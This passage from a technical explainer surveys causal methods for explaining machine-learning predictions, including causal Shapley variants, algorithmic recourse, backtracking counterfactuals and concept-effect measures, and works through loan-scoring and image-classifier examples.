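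Parafita and colleagues replace all these formulas with one learned structural causal model. The analyst supplies the causal graph and trains a neural network or a simpler model for each variable, until together the models reproduce the distribution of the records. To estimate v(S), the analyst fixes the features in S, simulates the remaining variables and averages the results.

The learned equations may be quite different from the real ones. This does not matter if v(S) is identifiable, because every model that matches the graph and the records will then give the same value. If v(S) is not identifiable, the learned model still produces a number, but it is unreliable. Parafita and colleagues therefore check each set and stop if v(S) is not identifiable for any one of them. With the lender's records, the procedure would stop at the set containing only education, because the records don't include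 regional prosperity.

They also found a way to skip many of the simulations. Suppose A influences Y only through B. Once B is fixed, setting A doesn't affect Y, so the set {A, B} has the same value as {B}. Their algorithm removes such redundant features from each set and checks whether it has already calculated the value of the remaining set. In random graphs with up to 20 features, where each possible arrow had a 10 percent chance of appearing, the share of sets that needed a simulation fell towards 10 percent as the graphs grew.

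On somewhat denser random graphs, the algorithm was about ten times as fast as calculating everything and twice as fast as merely storing repeated results. The gain was much smaller in a test with 100 features, because two random orders of that many features rarely produce the same set, which leaves less to reuse. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 26 minutes and 1 second without shortcuts and 21 minutes and 14 seconds with the algorithm. Training the causal model had taken 16 seconds, and the average estimation error was 0.00027.

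The shortcut also does nothing when every feature directly affects the result, as in the loan model and in any predictor that uses all of its inputs. Parafita and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary inputs, which is good advice when building a new model but not when explaining an existing one.

To test accuracy, they used artificial data for which they could calculate the true scores, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Learned models that matched the data more closely gave more accurate scores. Among the causal models, a linear one did worst and two flexible neural approaches did best. The results were similar when one common cause was hidden but all the required quantities were still identifiable. They gave the method the correct graph in all of these tests.

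The scores do not fully account for a real outcome in an individual case. Two people with the same education, age and seniority can have different salaries, and do-SHAP describes only the average salary for people like them. Parafita and colleagues prove that if the noise behind these differences is added to the outcome and shares no cause with the features, it should get the remainder, the actual salary minus the expected one.

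#### Following gradients instead

Even with shortcuts, Shapley values are impractical for thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method called integrated gradients. The ordinary version moves all the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. The causal version first estimates how much of each feature's movement its causes can explain, then gives those causes the credit for that part.

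In the loan model, the baseline applicant has E = 0 and I = 0. When education rises to 1, it accounts for 0.5 of the 2-unit rise in income. The asymmetric causal shares are therefore 2 points for education, 1 directly and 1 through income, and the remaining 3 for income. If the method learned the link between education and income from the lender's records, it would attribute a full unit of income to education, so education would get 3 points and income 2.

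Michiels and colleagues compared several methods on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features. They checked each method's ranking of the features against a ranking by the total effect of setting each one, which they could calculate exactly. Methods that ignore indirect effects were therefore bound to do badly. Causal integrated gradients ranked features without causes of their own almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values came close. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients also reduced computing times from hours to minutes. Both causal methods had access to the true equations linking the features.

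The researchers then tested their method on real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in the immune response. Their model predicted exposure from the activity of thousands of genes. The causal method ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon much higher than two standard methods did. The standard methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, which are often not the regulatory ones. A biologist looking for the origin of a response might prefer the causal ranking, but Michiels and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for debugging a model's odd behaviour. It also tends to concentrate credit on root causes and may undervalue the steps in between.

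### Giving credit to arrows

Every version so far can credit education for its effect on income or income for its effect on the score, but not both. Wang and colleagues' method, Shapley Flow, avoids this choice by giving credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Each arrow carries the current value of a cause to its effect. At the start, all the arrows carry values from a baseline case. The method then updates them one by one, follows each change through to the prediction, and averages over the possible orders.

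For the applicant with a score of 5, take the same baseline as before, with education and income both at 0. Education accounts for 0.5 of the applicant's income, so other influences must account for 1.5. The arrows then get:

```
education        -> score    1
education        -> income   1
other influences -> income   3
income           -> score    4
```

The arrows into income carry 1 point from education and 3 from other influences, and the arrow from income to the score carries all 4. Education's direct arrow to the score carries 1 more. The marginal shares are the amounts that reach the score through each arrow, 1 from education and 4 from income. The asymmetric causal shares are the total amounts that leave each source, 2 from education and 3 from the other influences. Both divisions correctly describe the same flow, measured at different places.

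Wang and colleagues call such a place a boundary. Whatever lies beyond it counts as the "model", and the arrows that cross it share the credit. They prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that meets four conditions:

- the arrows crossing any boundary add up to the full difference in the prediction;
- an arrow that never changes the prediction gets nothing;
- the credit for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of the credits;
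- an arrow that crosses two boundaries gets the same credit at both.

The Shapley Flow paper tested the method on linear models, where multiplying the coefficients gives the right answer. Shapley Flow made no errors on direct or indirect effects. Marginal values were right only about direct effects, and the conditional and asymmetric versions made errors on both. This confirms that the method works as intended, but linear models are the easy case because the order of the updates makes no difference.

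#### Interventions on single arrows

One drawback of Shapley Flow is that its credits do not translate into a single share for each feature. In the loan example, 2 points leave education and 4 leave income, which makes 6 for a score of 5, because the point that education contributes through income counts twice. Sun and colleagues developed DAG-SHAP to solve this problem. (DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph", the technical name for this kind of graph.)

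DAG-SHAP intervenes on one arrow at a time. It fixes the value that a cause sends along that arrow and leaves the cause's other arrows alone. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it, but otherwise every order is allowed. A feature's share is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows, averaged over these orders. Sun and colleagues want the shares to meet four conditions:

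- Causality: credit depends on the effects of interventions and not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Externality: a feature can get credit for what it achieves together with the features it influences.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit for its own contribution and not for what it inherits from its causes.

In the original loan model, DAG-SHAP gives education 2 points and income 3, the same as asymmetric causal values. The two methods differ when the features interact. With the formula f = E + 2I + E·I, the applicant scores 7, and an applicant with 0 for both features scores 0. Three orders are possible:

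| Order of arrows | Education → income | Education → score | Income → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education → income, education → score, income → score | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Education → income, income → score, education → score | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Education → score, education → income, income → score | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

On average, education gets 3 points and income gets 4. Asymmetric causal values would give 2.5 and 4.5, because they always reveal education in full before income. In the middle row, education's direct arrow comes last, when income is already 2, so education gets credit for the whole interaction, as the externality condition is meant to allow.

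Sun and colleagues' own example is less convincing. One feature, X₁, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The other, X₂, is X₁ plus noise with the same distribution, and the model outputs the larger of the two. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report DAG-SHAP values of 1.5 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, compared with causal Shapley values of 0.75 and 1.25. But their calculation starts from an output of 0, which is possible only if the noise is 0, then uses the average noise of 0.5 from the first step onwards and attributes that increase to X₁. If the calculation starts from the average prediction of 1, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5, and the causal Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.75. DAG-SHAP still gives X₁ more than its causal Shapley value, but no longer gives it more than X₂.

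According to Sun and colleagues, DAG-SHAP is the only one of the eight methods they compared that meets all four conditions. They say Shapley Flow fails on exogeneity because it allows only features without causes to contribute anything of their own. Wang and colleagues had already dealt with this by adding a separate noise node to each feature, like the "other influences" on income in the loan example. Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow out of their experiments because of the exogeneity objection, so their results do not show which of the two arrow-based methods works better.

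The table shows each method's average error in explaining a neural network. The census model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the wage model predicted weekly income from IQ, education and years in the job.

| Method | Artificial data | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
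| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with a second type of model. Nobody knows the true shares in such data, so Sun and colleagues constructed a benchmark. They split features into copies, one for each arrow, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. This procedure is very close to the definition of DAG-SHAP, so the errors show that the sampling algorithm approximates that definition well and that the other methods compute something else, but not that the definition is right.

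The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of arrows, so in practice the method uses a random sample. For a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, Sun and colleagues sampled 128 orders, which took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel processor threads. Two runs differed by about 5 percent on average, and tripling the number of orders reduced this to 3.7 percent. With 128 orders, a lender with a model of that size would need about 16 hours to explain 1,000 decisions one after another.

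## Asking what the model would have predicted for the same person

Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision than about how the score divides among the features. Suppose the lender approves every applicant who scores at least 7 and refuses the rest, including the applicant with E = 1 and I = 2, who scores 5.

That applicant might ask what profile would have earned the loan, or what actions would have produced such a profile. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, point out that the formula alone answers the first question, but the second also requires knowing how the features influence one another. Recourse is an action that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The survey covers more than 50 papers, and the vast majority of the methods in them find only profiles.

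### The nearest approved profile

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing a slightly different case that the model would have decided differently. They wanted such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and obtain better ones in future. A nearest counterfactual explanation solves this problem:

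```
minimise    distance(x, x_F)
such that   h(x) ≠ h(x_F)  and  x is plausible
```

Here x_F is the person's actual profile, x is the alternative and h is the model's decision. The optional plausibility condition can exclude profiles unlike any in the data.

The applicant's nearest approved profile depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, it is E = 1.4 and I = 2.8, which scores exactly 7. If distance is the sum of the changes in E and I, it is E = 1 and I = 3, so education isn't part of the explanation. If distance is the larger of the two changes, it is E at about 1.67 and I at about 2.67.

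An explanation of this kind names new values that would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call these values sufficient reasons and contrast them with necessary reasons, which are parts of the actual case that the decision depends on. In one of their examples, a model that plans outings recommends the beach whenever it is hot and never otherwise. The heat is a necessary reason for the beach, because any other temperature would change the recommendation. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the model recommends the cinema. This decision has no necessary reason, because whichever features change, some of their alternative values still lead to the cinema. Nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can give a necessary reason for every decision of every model.

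### Acting on the explanation

The applicant might read "E = 1.4 and I = 2.8" as advice and start with education. Raising education to 1.4 brings income only to 2.2 and the score to 5.8. The applicant would have to gain the other 0.6 of income some other way.

An adviser who treated the features as independent would notice that education alone could also reach the threshold, but would ask for too much of it:

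| Education | Score if income stayed at 2 | Income in the causal model | Score in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Education of 2 is enough, because income then rises to 2.5. The adviser who ignores this effect demands 3.

The last two columns come from the three counterfactual steps. Prosperity and the noise in income together contributed 1.5 to this applicant's income, and that amount stays the same when education changes. The lender would still need to know that a unit of education adds 0.5 to income. If it used the raw association in its records, where income rises by 1 for each unit of education, it would recommend education of about 1.67, and the applicant would then score only 6.33.

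Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that changing the features named in a nearest counterfactual explanation generally produces the promised profile only if those features influence no others. They propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest profile:

```
minimise    cost(A)
such that   h(x_A) ≠ h(x_F)  and  A is feasible
```

The profile x_A is what the same person would have after action A. When noise is simply added in each equation, every feature that the person doesn't act on gets the value

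```
new value = old value + g(new causes) − g(old causes)
```

where g is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's causes. For the applicant's income, this is 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

In one example, a bank grants a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. A customer has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The nearest approved profile has the same salary and $5,000 more in the bank. But people save 30 percent of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these increases meet the threshold. The raise is about half as large a change as the extra $5,000, relative to how much salaries and balances vary.

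Karimi and his co-authors also tried the method on German credit data, using age, sex, the amount of credit and the repayment period. The model classified one 32-year-old man as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual explanation would have had him wait six years, while the action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. For 50 rejected people, advice based on nearest counterfactual explanations required on average 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. The researchers calculated effort with their own formula, using equations they had fitted to the data. They had also proved that their method can never require more effort when the equations are right, so the experiment measures how much effort it saves and doesn't test whether the advice works for real borrowers.

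The search for an action also has to respect what people can do:

- A person's race can't change at all.
- A credit score can change, but only as a result of changes in other things, such as savings.
- A bank balance can change directly, and someone who borrows from family to raise it can keep saving from their salary as before. An intervention that replaced the whole equation for savings would wrongly cancel that habit.

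The effort a change requires is harder to specify. In the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) argues that effort is subjective, so no single formula for measuring it suits everyone, and that actions need time to take effect. A year of study may eventually raise the applicant's income, but it won't help with an application next month.

Ignoring causal links can also make advice too optimistic. Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that grants a cash loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so an adviser who treats the two as independent would recommend earning 0.5 more. But people who earn more also spend more. If each extra unit of income adds α to spending, the necessary raise is

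```
0.5 / (1 − α)
```

With α = 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of 1, and the lender would refuse again after a raise of 0.5. With α = 0.8, the required raise is 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise is large enough.

### Changing the outcome as well as the score

An action can be easy and effective but still useless to the lender if, like the cough drops in the Covid example, it changes only the prediction. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer whose model predicts lower risk for minivans because defensive drivers tend to buy them. Buying a minivan would lower the predicted risk without making the driver any safer.

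In their later work on improvement-focused recourse, König and colleagues replace the requirement that the model's decision change with one about the real outcome Y:

```
minimise    cost(a)
such that   P(Y = 1 after action a, given the person's features before it) ≥ γ
```

The adviser chooses the confidence level γ. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the search never recommends buying a minivan, which is not a cause. The person also needs the model's prediction to reflect the improvement. If the model's average prediction after the action equals the true probability of a good outcome, and the model accepts people whose predictions are above a threshold t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance is at least 90 percent.

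They compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In one, an employer's model predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from traces such as the number of contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nearest counterfactual explanations and minimal interventions both recommended only polishing the GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort. In the three datasets where gaming the model was possible and easy, almost nobody who followed the first two methods' advice improved.

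The extra effort gave some protection against changes to the model. When the researchers fitted other models of similar accuracy to the same data, those models usually rejected people who had followed the older kinds of advice but accepted nearly as many of those who had really improved as the original model had. In all of these tests, the methods had correct causal knowledge, which a real employer would rarely have. As the 2021 paper acknowledges, even genuine improvement may not be enough when places are limited, because the threshold can rise once many applicants improve.

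Buying a minivan, like opening dummy credit card accounts, may also stop working once the insurer retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if people who follow it still get the favourable decision after their actions change the data and the best model for the changed data replaces the old one.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* analyses this cycle for linear models in which the cost of a change grows with its square. The best amount of effort to put into each feature is proportional to the feature's total effect on the score divided by its cost. In the loan model, education and income each have a total effect of 2, so with equal costs the applicant should put equal effort into both. An applicant who ignored the link between them would put twice as much effort into income as into education. The paper proves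 that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if applicants don't respond too strongly to each new version. In its experiments on credit data, taking causal links into account reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome.

### Answers that no data can settle

Comparing an applicant with similar people who have already taken the recommended action can mislead when used in place of a counterfactual. Plečko and his co-authors show this with a model that has four yes-or-no features and approves anyone with at least three of them. The third feature is possible only for people who have the first, and half of those people have it. Suppose an applicant with none of the four acquires the first and the fourth. People who have those two but lack the second and third are never approved, which suggests that the action is pointless. But the applicant lacked the third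 feature because they lacked the first. Once they acquire the first, they have an even chance of gaining the third, so the action succeeds half of the time.

That answer relies on knowing the equations. Without them, an analyst can't choose between the same researchers' two models, which produce identical data. The additive model is W = X + U, and the reversing model flips the sign of U when X = 1. For a person with X = 0 and W = −0.5, changing X to 1 would have led to refusal under the additive model and approval under the reversing one. For a person with X = 0 and W = 0.5, the same change would have led to approval under the additive model and refusal under the reversing one.

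Karimi's formula for minimal interventions would always give the additive answer, because it assumes that noise is added. This gives a definite recommendation, but no records or experiments on X can confirm the assumption here. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and instead proposes actions that succeed with high probability.

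#### Necessity and sufficiency

Even when individual answers are out of reach, it may be possible to say something about how common they are. In 1999 Pearl defined two probabilities for a cause X and a result Y, each either 0 or 1:

```
probability of necessity   = P(Y would be 0 under X = 0, given that X = 1 and Y = 1)
probability of sufficiency = P(Y would be 1 under X = 1, given that X = 0 and Y = 0)
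```

The probability of necessity corresponds to the legal "but-for" test of whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where both the cause and the result were absent, and is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can differ greatly for the same cause. In the loan model, if prosperity and the noise terms are normally distributed, about 68 percent of approved applicants with education E = 2 would have missed the threshold with E = 1. Only about 16 percent of refused applicants with E = 1 would have reached it with E = 2. The extra education adds 2 points to everyone's score, but most of these refused applicants are more than 2 points short.

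Data that can't determine such a probability can still limit it to a range. In both the additive and reversing models, an experiment would find that 50 percent of people get approval with X = 1 and 16 percent with X = 0. The share of people who would get approval with X = 1 but refusal with X = 0 must therefore be at least 34 percent. It can't exceed 50 percent, because only 50 percent get approval with X = 1. The additive model gives the minimum, 34 percent, and the reversing model gives the maximum, 50 percent.

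### Applying a second time

A counterfactual describes the same occasion with one thing changed, but a refused applicant has to apply again later. In the exam example, Plečko and his co-authors give the test score T an equation:

```
T = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep
```

X is 1 for students who attend office hours, the other terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scores 0. Attending would have raised the score to 1, a pass, with ability, stress and sleep held fixed. At the second attempt, ability is the same but stress and sleep are new draws, so the student has a 50 percent chance of passing after attending office hours and about a 29 percent chance without following that advice.

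The difference can be larger for the loan applicant, whose income was higher than expected from their education and an average region. Suppose regional prosperity stays the same but U_I is a yearly fluctuation, redrawn before the next application. Good luck probably raised the first year's income, and it may not return. If all the noise is normally distributed, raising education to 2 gives the applicant only about a 28 percent chance of approval, although the counterfactual score is exactly 7.

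Forecasting a second attempt therefore requires knowing how much of the noise persists. The researchers begin with a condition they call post-recourse stability, which holds if the part of the noise that changes is drawn from the same distribution as before. Practice effects would violate it, because students who have already seen one exam tend to do better on the next.

Under this condition, ordinary records show how income varies among people with a given level of education, both before and after the action. They don't show where in that range a particular person will land the second time. The method handles this in three steps:

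1. Find the person's rank among people with the same causes, for example their income rank among people with equal education.
2. Draw a new rank that is related to the old one. A parameter τ sets the strength of the relation, from 1 (the same rank as before) to 0 (an unrelated rank).
3. Convert the new rank into a value, using the person's new causes, and continue along the graph to the decision.

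The function that links the two ranks is called a copula. An analyst can't estimate τ from ordinary records alone, so has to try several values. With data on some people's features both before and after they acted, the analyst can estimate τ and test whether this type of copula fits. If it doesn't fit, the method predicts each new value directly from the old value, the old causes and the new causes.

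The researchers applied this to 10,459 applications for home equity credit. They chose applicants who had been refused and had many late payments and high balances, then simulated an improvement in both. Lower values of τ gave a wider spread of predicted scores, so the chance of approval depended on τ, which was not in the data.

The other tests had to use simulated second applications. With 500 before-and-after cases, the test of the copula usually detected when it was wrong and rarely raised false alarms. In a population where everyone's rank rose after acting, predicting directly from old and new values was most accurate. Ignoring people's old values was less accurate, and assuming the copula, which was wrong here, was least accurate. Lenders could collect real data by recording what happens to people who reapply, but the records would cover only people the model had previously refused.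 The method also assumes that the features have no hidden common causes, so it can't be used on the loan records.

### Changing the background instead

Every counterfactual so far sets education by intervention and leaves its causes unchanged. But when people say "if this applicant had more education", they sometimes imagine a different history that would have led to more education in the normal way, perhaps a childhood in a richer region.

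Philosophers call this backtracking, because the reasoning goes from a change back to its causes. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formally defines it within structural causal models. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions, preferably by as little as possible, whereas an interventional counterfactual keeps the background conditions and replaces one of the equations.

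For the applicant to have E = 2 with every equation intact, R + U_E must be 1 higher. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, adds 0.5 to each. Income then rises by 0.5 because of the education and by another 0.5 because of the region:

| | Education | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Intervention | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Backtracking | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The backtracking score is 3 points higher, the same as the average score difference between applicants whose education differs by one unit. It describes a realistic applicant with more education and may help explain why such applicants do well. It would be bad advice, since the applicant can study now but can't change where they grew up.

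*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) extends the idea to learned models, tracing a desired change back to small changes in hidden variables. Some philosophers hold that all counterfactuals should work like this, because under the same laws of nature, a person would have studied longer only if something earlier had also been different. The 2022 paper treats the two readings as answers to different questions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a single definition of causation can cover both, depending on whether the background may vary across the alternatives.

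### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shapley values can also use counterfactuals about one individual. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, start from the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened to the same person if a set of features Z had taken someone else's values:

```
effect of Z = average of [ Y for this person
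                           − Y for this person with Z set to a random other person's values ]
```

Testing one feature at a time can miss a cause, so the method tests sets of features. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, it stays wet unless both are removed. Drawing the alternative values from the population also gives more weight to unusual causes. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but a random alternative situation would almost always contain oxygen too, so oxygen gets little credit compared with lightning.

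A feature's counterfactual Shapley value is the average amount it adds to this effect, over all the orders in which features can join Z. For the original loan formula, the shares are 1.5 for education and 3.5 for income, the same as causal Shapley values. The results differ when features interact, as in f = E + 2I + E·I, where the applicant scores 7 and the average score is 2. Causal Shapley values divide the 5 points into 1.75 for education and 3.25 for income, while the counterfactual shares are 1 and 4. They differ because the causal version averages over everyone's circumstances at each step, while the counterfactual version keeps this applicant's own, including the extra 1.5 of income that doesn't come from education.

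The paper's central requirement is that a feature should get a score of zero if, given what we know about the case, changing it could not have changed the result.

 

Lee and colleagues also want a feature to get a non-zero share whenever a method that meets this requirement could detect its influence, and a larger share when its positive effect is more unusual. They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three conditions, apart from exceptional models where effects happen to cancel out.

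#### Coloured digits

They tested the values on images of handwritten digits in which colour was strongly associated with the digit. Lower digits had paler colours, and zeros were completely white. One classifier learned from the coloured images. Another first converted every image to grey, so it could not use colour.

Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers because colour was equally informative about both predictions. Causal Shapley values correctly assigned colour no credit in the grey classifier. But in the colour classifier they assigned it credit even for zeros, which are white, so changing their hue has no effect. This happened because causal Shapley values average over all digits, most of which have a visible colour.

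The counterfactual value for colour was zero for every prediction of the grey classifier. For the colour classifier's zeros, the researchers could calculate only a range, because the data did not identify the exact value. The range included zero, which is consistent with the right answer but doesn't establish it.

#### Smiles and open mouths

The other main experiment used CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a classifier might use other signs of a smile as a shortcut. The researchers trained one classifier on the ordinary data and another on data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated.

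One portrait shows a man smiling with his mouth closed. Lee and colleagues assume that a smile can open a mouth but never close it, so this smile had no effect on his mouth. The smile should therefore get no credit for the prediction of the reweighted classifier, whose training did not favor the shortcut. For that classifier, the smile's conditional and causal values were positive, but its counterfactual value was indistinguishable from zero. For the ordinary classifier, the counterfactual value was positive.

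The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 portraits for each combination of smiling or not and mouth open or closed. They expected the classifiers to differ on people who smiled with closed mouths and people who had open mouths without smiling. In both groups, the signs of the counterfactual values differed significantly between the classifiers (p < 0.001). Conditional and causal values generally did not distinguish them. The researchers based the expected answers on their reasoning about smiles and training data, and did not independently measure what each classifier had learned. The test with digits is stronger because a classifier that receives only grey images cannot respond to hue.

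## Effects of concepts in images and text

A classifier that predicts whether a mouth is open takes the colour values of pixels as input. So a developer who wants to know how a smile affects the prediction has no entry for smiling to change, whereas a lender can change the entry for education. Similarly, a language model that screens job applications receives a string of words, with no separate field for the applicant's experience.

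Changing pixels or words involves no confounding, since they are the model's own inputs, but the results are rarely useful. An image can have millions of pixels, and changing one usually has no effect on the prediction. Even a map of the pixels that matter most doesn't show whether the model responded to an object's colour, shape or position. Words carry more meaning, but the tone of a review depends on many of them, and a customer can complain about slow service without using the word "slow".

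Concepts such as smiling or work experience make explanations shorter and clearer, but they reintroduce confounding. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. If a classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars, editing out the cars would leave its output almost unchanged. Photographs with cars would still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles.

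Adjustment would require a record of everything that makes the two concepts occur together, such as the type of street and the photographer's habits, and nobody has such a record for ordinary photographs. Comparing images with identical pixels doesn't help either, because the pixels are effects of the concepts and determine the model's output.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues put the concepts at the start of the causal graph:

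```
concepts and other influences -> image -> prediction
```

The developer has the second arrow, which is the trained model f, but usually knows little about the process that turns concepts into images. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the definition is:

```
causal concept effect = average f(image) under do(C = 1)
                        − average f(image) under do(C = 0)
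```

A concept's measured effect depends on how the image is produced. Pasting the same picture of a car onto every photograph is a different intervention from having a car drive into the scene. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

This definition leaves out indirect effects because it holds the other concepts fixed. For example, it compares smiling and unsmiling faces whose mouths are equally open. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) add a causal model of the concepts, so that setting one concept can change others before the image is generated. They then calculate the probability that a smile would be sufficient to change the prediction, or a range for that probability if the equations linking the concepts are unknown.

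#### Red and green bars

In a simple experiment, Goyal and colleagues showed how far a correlational score can be from the causal effect. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where each bar was red or green. They could recolour any bar without changing the rest of the image, so they knew the exact effect of colour.

They compared it with a popular score called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV uses a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with a concept from images without it. The score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the output for a given class.

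In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical bars were red. The network still learned not to use colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the effect of colour was zero, but colour's TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

The table gives results for other mixtures. The "average difference" compares predictions for red bars with predictions for green ones, without any intervention.

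| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Average difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.21 in the top row is about what a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60 percent of red bars and 40 percent of green bars are horizontal, which gives a difference of 0.2. In the other rows the networks relied on colour, but neither correlational score shows how much.

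Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation distorted the TCAV score. Another reason may be that, in the formula given by Bjøru and colleagues, TCAV measures how often the response to the concept is positive, not how much the prediction would change. A tiny positive response in every image therefore gives the same score of 1.0 as a large one.

### When the concept labels are confounded

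A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a list of concepts from an image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Training it requires people to label the concepts in each image, and the surroundings in the image can mislead the labelers.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, found errors in the concept labels of a collection of 11,788 bird photographs labeled for 312 concepts. In one photograph, the light and reflections made a pelagic cormorant look green, and the annotator was certain that its back was green. Because the light affected both the pixels and the label, a network trained on such labels could learn to report a green back whenever the scene looks green.

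They remove the confounder's influence with two-stage regression, a method from economics. The method needs an instrument, a variable that affects the cause of interest but is unrelated to the confounder. The first stage predicts the cause from the instrument. The second stage uses these predictions instead of the recorded values. Because the predictions vary only with the instrument, they don't carry the confounder's influence.

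Here the instrument is the bird's species. The model behind the method is:

```
concept label = part that depends on species + part that depends on context + noise
```

If context and noise are unrelated to species, averaging the labels within a species leaves the first part plus a constant. Training then has three steps:

1. Replace each concept label with its average for that species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
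3. Train a second network to predict the species from the predicted concepts.

For the cormorant, the annotator's label for a green back was 1, the average for the species was 0.12, and the new model predicted 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 percent of test images, compared with 39.5 percent for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Bahadori and Heckerman also removed the concepts that each method ranked least important and retrained the second network. The new model lost less accuracy relative to its starting accuracy, which suggests that its ranking was better.

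The assumption about context is hard to defend for birds, which live in particular habitats. If most photographs of a species show it against green water, averaging doesn't remove the error. Averaging also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. In simulations, the method recovered the true concepts perfectly only when the confounder and the class label affected entirely separate aspects of the data.

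### Making the counterfactual input

Even with better labels, measuring how much a prediction depends on a concept requires producing a second image or text that differs only in that concept.

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Their network also took the concept and the class as inputs. It could generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, or encode a real image and rebuild it with the concept reversed.

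One test of both approaches used photographs of bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted onto some of them. When the object appeared in 99 percent of bathrooms and 1 percent of showers, its true effect on the classifier was 0.69. Pairs of artificial images gave an estimate of 0.65, but altering real images gave only 0.35. The estimates from real images were also too low in most of the bar datasets.

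A generative model also learns from confounded images, so if cars usually appear with bicycles, a request for a bicycle may also produce a car. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect on the prediction, and changing a random label should have none. Their model for coloured digits passed both. Changing the class had an effect of 0.152, where the maximum was about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. They note that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct, and neither check would reveal an unwanted car.

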